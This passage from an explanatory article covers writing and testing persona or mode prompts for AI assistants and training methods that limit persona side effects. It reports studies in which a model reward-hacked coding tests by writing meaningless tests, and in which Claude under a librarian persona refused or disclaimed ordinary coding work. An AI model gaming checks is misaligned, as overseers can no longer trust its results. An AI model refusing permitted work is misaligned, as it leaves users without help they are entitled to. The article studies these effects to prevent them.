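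Those styles may have spread because they were harmless and so didn't conflict with the model's training as a helpful assistant, or because the synthetic documents linked only unsafe behaviour to the token. Similarly, mentioning goblins was compatible with being helpful, and nothing in the published part of the "Nerdy" prompt linked it to that personality.

The remaining training data probably mattered at least as much. O'Brien and colleagues put the token on every conversation containing dangerous advice. Creature words appeared throughout OpenAI's fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If many of those examples lacked the "Nerdy" prompt, they taught the habit directly to the default assistant, which would explain how a model that never had the mode picked it up.

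The wording of the training prompt is less likely to explain the spread. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes how a model can learn to express a trait only in contexts that resemble its training. Varying the wording of the training prompt weakens this effect and lets both good and bad traits spread to other contexts. If OpenAI used one fixed "Nerdy" prompt, that should have helped confine the goblins to that mode.

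Developers can also train a model not to change outside the mode. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = loss on the mode's examples + D(original default replies, new default replies)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the model's default replies keep the same probabilities, and it grows as they change. The researchers used it while training the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which the habit had spread so widely. In Qwen, the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. Mixing the original model's default replies into the training data worked about as well.

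Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for "Nerdy", gave a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems with a flaw that let it pass by writing its own meaningless test. Without the penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With a version of the penalty designed for reinforcement learning, it cheated in at most 0.2% of replies under any of the four prompts, including the one used in training. Developers want to remove cheating under every prompt, but a developer training a playful mode would need to check that the penalty hadn't also removed the playfulness from that mode.

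## How to write and test a mode prompt

Most designers can't retrain the model behind their product, but they can choose the words of the mode prompt. They can leave out the display label, describe behaviours instead of a character, and state what the mode must not change. A company that controls the model can also train the mode into it.

| Choice | Reason | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
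| Keep the display label out of the prompt | The word's associations stay out too | The model doesn't know what the user calls the mode | Reasoning alone |
| Describe behaviours instead of a character | The model has less to infer | A longer prompt, perhaps a flatter voice | Experiments with game-playing and coding, none with mode names |
| State what must not change | The model has a limit to follow | Vague limits may do little, and broad ones may mute the mode | Mixed results |
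| Train the mode | The character is harder to dislodge | Habits can spread to other modes | Experiments with small models |

### Choosing the words

Leaving the display label out of the prompt has very little downside, because a menu can show "Unhinged" while the prompt describes only the behaviour. Users may still use the word themselves, for instance by complaining that the assistant isn't unhinged enough.

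Removing the name doesn't necessarily remove the character. For *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had an AI write prompts that would make models impolite, and told it not to use the word "impolite". One of the prompts describes a "sharp-tongued, condescending assistant" that treats the user as a nuisance. On a scale where 100 means the replies show no sign of the trait and 0 means it dominates every reply, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B scored 0, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.7. The prompts described rudeness, so this was the intended effect, but a designer who deletes "unhinged" and keeps a vivid description of an unhinged person may have changed very little.

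Describing behaviours has more evidence behind it. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same four stages and the same four actions (reading, talking, testing and moving). The games differed only in their story, in which the player investigated a disease outbreak, an IT fault or a theft from a mansion. Three models played 1,890 sessions in total under ten personas, each about 80 words long.

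The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical game and ran the most tests in the crime game, even though these habits often went with worse results. The personas that stayed recognisable across games tended to mention something the player could do. For example, one that "prefers learning through conversation" stayed fairly consistent, while one given to high-level thinking did not. When Wang and colleagues removed the action words from a persona that had transferred well but left in its psychological description, its consistency across games fell by 95%.

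That result is about consistency, not side effects, and it comes from older models playing games. It still suggests that a model told to "be unfiltered" may behave very differently when asked about tax than when asked about an ex-husband, because "unfiltered" doesn't specify an action.

A biography leaves the model even more to infer. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts, running each task five times per prompt. One prompt told the life story of Linnea, a research librarian, and contained nothing about programming. Under that prompt, Claude added a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, typically that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and gave no code at all in 12. On average, its code passed 67% of the tests, down from 92%. GPT-5.5 never mentioned being a librarian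 and wrote the code almost as well as before.

Another prompt described Ron, a minimalist engineer, and included a remark that his code tends to run short. Claude's replies became 30% shorter and GPT-5.5's 25% shorter. The remark about length may explain why both models wrote less, although the prompt also included a biography of Ron. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, decided to count the disclaimers only after noticing them, so that finding needs to be replicated. The refusals are still a clear off-target effect, because the prompt contained no instruction to refuse work.

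Decorative details can also do harm. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant attributes such as names and favourite colours often lowered models' performance on tasks, even in the largest models tested. A designer should therefore have a reason for every fact in a character's biography. These experiments didn't measure whether a plainer prompt makes the mode less enjoyable.

### What must stay fixed

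Stating limits in a mode prompt may work as a direct instruction and also make the model less likely to play some characters, but measured results are uneven. Asking for inoffensive jokes helped only partly in Dogra and colleagues' study. *Principled Personas* found that attempts to make models ignore irrelevant details helped the most capable models but often failed with smaller ones.

A specific limit probably works better than a general one, though this is inferred rather than tested. "Don't be offensive" doesn't define what counts as offensive, and a model with a comedian persona may interpret it loosely. "Don't make jokes about ethnicity, religion or disability" leaves less to interpretation because it names the subjects to avoid.

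Designers can base some of a mode's limits on AI companies' own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, lets developers and users change defaults such as tone but not override certain rules. OpenAI applies the same distinction to ChatGPT's personalities.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows a developer to give Claude another name and personality, but not to use that persona to make Claude abandon its principles. It compares Claude to an actor, whose values stay the same from part to part. In any persona, Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, and it should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should also refuse to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. That last rule seems to let Claude play an insulting comedian for a user who has chosen one, but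 only until the user gets upset.

Claude's refusals as Linnea didn't break any of the safety rules above, but they showed that a persona can affect more than tone. A designer therefore has to test the limits as well as write them down.

### Rewriting an "unfiltered" prompt

Suppose a designer wants an assistant that gets to the point, gives opinions and skips needless warnings. An invented first draft might read:

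> You are Unfiltered, a brutally honest AI with no patience for political correctness. Say what everyone else is too scared to say.

The draft mentions none of the three things the designer wanted, apart from a general appeal to honesty. "Brutally" asks for harshness. "No patience for political correctness" resembles the line about giving offence that xAI's ablations linked to Grok's extremist posts. The second sentence encourages the model to treat an opinion as honest because it is unpopular. A better version would be:

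> Answer the question in your first sentence. If the user asks about a plan, a product or a piece of writing, give a clear opinion and name the biggest weakness. Leave out warnings unless the user could be harmed without them. Mild swearing is fine. These instructions change only your wording. Keep your usual standards of accuracy, safety rules and respect for people and groups. If the user is upset or in danger, stop swearing and reply gently.

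The menu can still call this mode "Unfiltered". Each instruction in the first paragraph describes something a tester could find in a reply. The line about swearing sets a level and, unlike Grok's old instructions, doesn't tell the model to match the tone of the conversation.

Nobody has tested this rewrite. It gives the model less personality, which may disappoint a user who expected a stand-up comic. It also still describes a blunt person who swears a little, so the model could infer other traits from that description.

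### A test with five conditions

The designer can test how the mode name affects behavior by giving the same model the same user messages under five prompts. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Condition | Text added to the standing instructions | Off-target replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | "You are an AI assistant." | 2% |
| Description only | The rewritten instructions | 4% |
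| Description with a meaningless name | "You are in Mode 4", then the rewritten instructions | 5% |
| Description with the real name | "You are in Unfiltered Mode", then the rewritten instructions | 12% |
| Real name only | "You are in Unfiltered Mode" | 21% |

The word's own effect is the rate with the real name minus the rate with "Mode 4":

12% − 5% = 7 percentage points

Subtracting the rate for the description alone would be less precise than subtracting the rate for "Mode 4". Adding any name makes the prompt longer and tells the model that it is in a special mode, and either change could affect the replies. The "Mode 4" prompt uses the same sentence as the prompt being tested, but its name has almost no associations. The number does suggest that there are other modes, so a careful tester would try several meaningless names.

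With 1,000 user messages in each condition, the margin of error for a 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.024

The word's effect is therefore 7 points, give or take about 2.4. With only 100 messages per condition, the margin of error would be about 7.7 points, so the tester couldn't rule out that the word did nothing. The one-point gap between "Mode 4" and the description alone is too small to interpret even with 1,000 messages.

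The formula assumes that the 1,000 results are independent. Twenty replies to each of 50 questions would be weaker evidence, because one odd question could produce twenty odd replies. Li and colleagues therefore group the replies by question when they calculate intervals, and a tester of mode names could do the same.

The bare name is worth testing even if the designer would never use it alone. In the invented results, it adds 19 points to the neutral rate, but only 7 points when the description accompanies it. The description has apparently narrowed the word's meaning. If the name had a large effect alone but none alongside the description, the description might have ruled out the word's unwanted associations, or it might already have introduced the same ones. A high off-target rate for the description alone would suggest the second explanation.

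### What to measure, and for how long

The test should measure the requested behaviours as well as off-target effects. Here, the tester could count how many replies answer the question in the first sentence and how many contain an unnecessary warning. The tester should decide which behaviours count as requested before seeing any replies.

The off-target measures should cover the problems that personas have already caused:

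- insults beyond the requested tone, and stereotypes about groups
- errors on factual questions
- answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- failures to follow formatting instructions or to do the task at all
- claims to be human or to have a human past

Some of these can be scored with a program or a fixed answer. For the rest, people should check a sample of the judge model's ratings in every condition, because the model may wrongly rate a rude tone as harmful.

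No list will be complete. Salomon and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and did not predict that a coding assistant would claim to be a librarian. Someone should read a batch of replies from each condition, preferably without knowing which prompt produced them, and then test whether any surprising behavior recurs with new messages.

Average rates can hide changes too. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, proposes counting how often a persona reverses the model's decision to answer or refuse a request. If a mode makes a model refuse ten questions it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same even though twenty decisions have flipped. In Qwen3.5-4B, assigned traits moved the refusal rate for harmless requests by 13.1 percentage points on average, while 21.0% of individual decisions flipped. Running the neutral prompt twice would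 show how many flips happen by chance.

Testers should continue most of these measurements throughout long conversations, because a persona can fade quickly in one model and hardly at all in another. Some conversations should be about code and others should involve a distressed user, since the subject also affects how far a model moves from its Assistant persona. Recording which traits appear together in each conversation would help show whether the mode name brings in a whole character.

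Testing a mode name requires several synonyms, because running "unfiltered" on a thousand messages reduces the uncertainty about that word's effects but provides no evidence about "uncensored", "raw" or "blunt". If all four words have similar side effects, their shared meaning is the likely cause. If only one word has side effects, the designer can choose another.

Each model also needs its own test, as the librarian's refusals show. A prompt can even have the opposite of its intended effect. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a study of language models playing the board game Ludo, a model called Haiku was prompted to "play safely". When it had to choose between safety and capturing a piece, it captured 88% of the time, compared with 66% under a neutral prompt.

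### Changing the model

Companies that control the model's parameters can also limit its activations while it runs, as Lu and colleagues did, or use three other methods that involve training.

Cao's method, trait-invariant safety tuning, aims to keep a model's decisions about harmful requests the same whatever persona the prompt assigns. It starts with fifteen traits, including an extremely agreeable person, a librarian and "an unfiltered AI with no restrictions". Twelve are for training and three are for testing. For each training request, training pushes the model's behaviour with a trait towards its own behaviour without one. Zhao and colleagues' penalty did roughly the reverse, by keeping the default behaviour fixed while a mode changed.

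The most successful version matches only part of the model's activations. Cao measured how each trait shifts the activations for harmful requests and found that four directions account for 77% to 79% of the variation in these shifts. Training then penalises differences only along those four directions. The table shows results before and after training, with capability averaged over four standard tests.

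| Model | Flipped decisions, harmful requests | Flipped decisions, harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4% → 5.7% | 11.4% → 4.5% | 14.0% → 15.5% | 52.8 → 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% → 4.0% | 21.0% → 7.5% | 22.0% → 23.0% | 69.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 18.1% → 4.7% | 20.3% → 7.7% | 25.4% → 24.1% | 69.9 → 69.9 |

Flips also became less common for the three traits left out of training. The training reduced capability negligibly, though two of the models refused slightly more harmless requests. Its effect on flexibility is harder to judge, because Cao measured refusals and not whether the trained models could still sound like a librarian or a hacker. Some modes should also change what a model refuses. In a mode for children, for example, a model should refuse more than it does by default, and this training would work against that.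 The method isn't designed to prevent factual mistakes or stereotypes in jokes, and all three models are small.

Persona unlearning is a more drastic method, in which Li and colleagues try to make a model unable to adopt a particular persona even when a prompt requests it. They compute a persona vector from 400 pairs of replies. Each pair answers the same question, once with the persona and once with a desirable opposite. They then train the model so that, just before it replies to a prompt requesting the persona, its activations lie no further along that vector than they would under a prompt requesting the opposite. The training also keeps the rest of the model's activity close to what the opposite prompt produces, so that it still answers sensibly.

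Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.7 to 100 for impoliteness and from 3.6 to 100 for flattery, on a scale where 100 means no sign of the persona. The change mostly persisted with newly written prompts and in five-turn conversations, but an AI attacker with five attempts at each question lowered the flattery score to 75.5.

This method reduces capability more. The average score on four standard tests fell by about 3 to 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the persona, and by 11 points when the team removed apathy from Qwen3.8-27B. Removing rudeness also lowered Llama's instruction-following score by about 10 points. The replies can also be less useful. When asked whether to empty an emergency fund to pay a medical bill, the original Llama was insulting but advised against it. The edited model politely declined to give personal financial advice and offered general guidance.

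A company could hardly use unlearning on the model behind an "Unhinged" mode, because the mode needs some of the rudeness that unlearning removes. The method makes more sense for traits that no mode should have, such as malice.

The third method trains a character into the model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one. A larger model played each persona, and three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters learned to prefer its replies to their own. The trained models then wrote descriptions of themselves, talked with copies of themselves, and were trained on the resulting text.

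Maiya and colleagues compared trained models with models given only a system prompt by telling each one to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained ones were more likely to stay in character. A judge model also found the trained models' replies more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Gemma 3 4B the figure was 57%, close to an even split, so prompting isn't always the poorer choice.

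They report little or no loss of capability except in a deliberately malicious persona. But in their results, Qwen's score for avoiding common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. The flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths, so excessive warmth can't easily explain both falls. Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than 10 points with the same training.

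Robustness is also a drawback in a mode, because a user who says "stop joking, this is serious" wants the model to drop the character, and a model trained into the character may be slower to do so. Training doesn't avoid persona generalisation either. Maiya and colleagues found that their models became less inclined to show traits opposed to the chosen persona, although the statements described only the desired traits. That is welcome if the designer likes everything that comes with the character, but OpenAI had to audit its rewards to discover that training for nerdiness had also favoured mentions of goblins.

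### The case for vivid characters

The display label for a mode can be as vivid as the company likes if it stays out of the prompt. People may well choose a mode because it sounds fun, and a product manager might argue that "Unhinged" is therefore a better name than "Direct answers with mild swearing", but this only supports using it as the display label. The product manager might also object that a list of rules may produce a mode that nobody wants to use.

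The objection is stronger when applied to the prompt. A character gives the model a way to handle cases that the writer of a rule didn't think of. Models also break rules, and Salomon and colleagues cite research in which even strong models didn't reliably follow explicit instructions about length. Their own Ron prompt made the structure of Claude's code more consistent across attempts. The sarcastic and loving models that Maiya and colleagues trained were coherent because they had learned a character, not just a set of phrases.

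But characters are reliable only when the model infers what the designer intended. Claude inferred that a librarian shouldn't write code, which is a coherent reading of the part but useless to someone who needs a program. GPT-5.5 hardly played the part. In *LUDOBENCH*, persona instructions mostly had weak effects. The "greedy" persona had the strongest, probably because it came with the concrete goal of advancing towards home. Wang and colleagues left direct commands such as "always read before talking" out of their personas because they assumed these would transfer between games too easily to be interesting.

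None of these studies compares a vivid character with an equally long list of rules and measures both the requested behaviour and the side effects. On present evidence, a sensible compromise is a short description of manner followed by concrete behaviours and limits. The designer can then test whether adding the mode's name helps. If "Unfiltered" makes replies noticeably more direct than "Mode 4" does, the designer can weigh that benefit against the 7 extra points of off-target replies. If it doesn't, the name can stay in the menu and be left out of the prompt.
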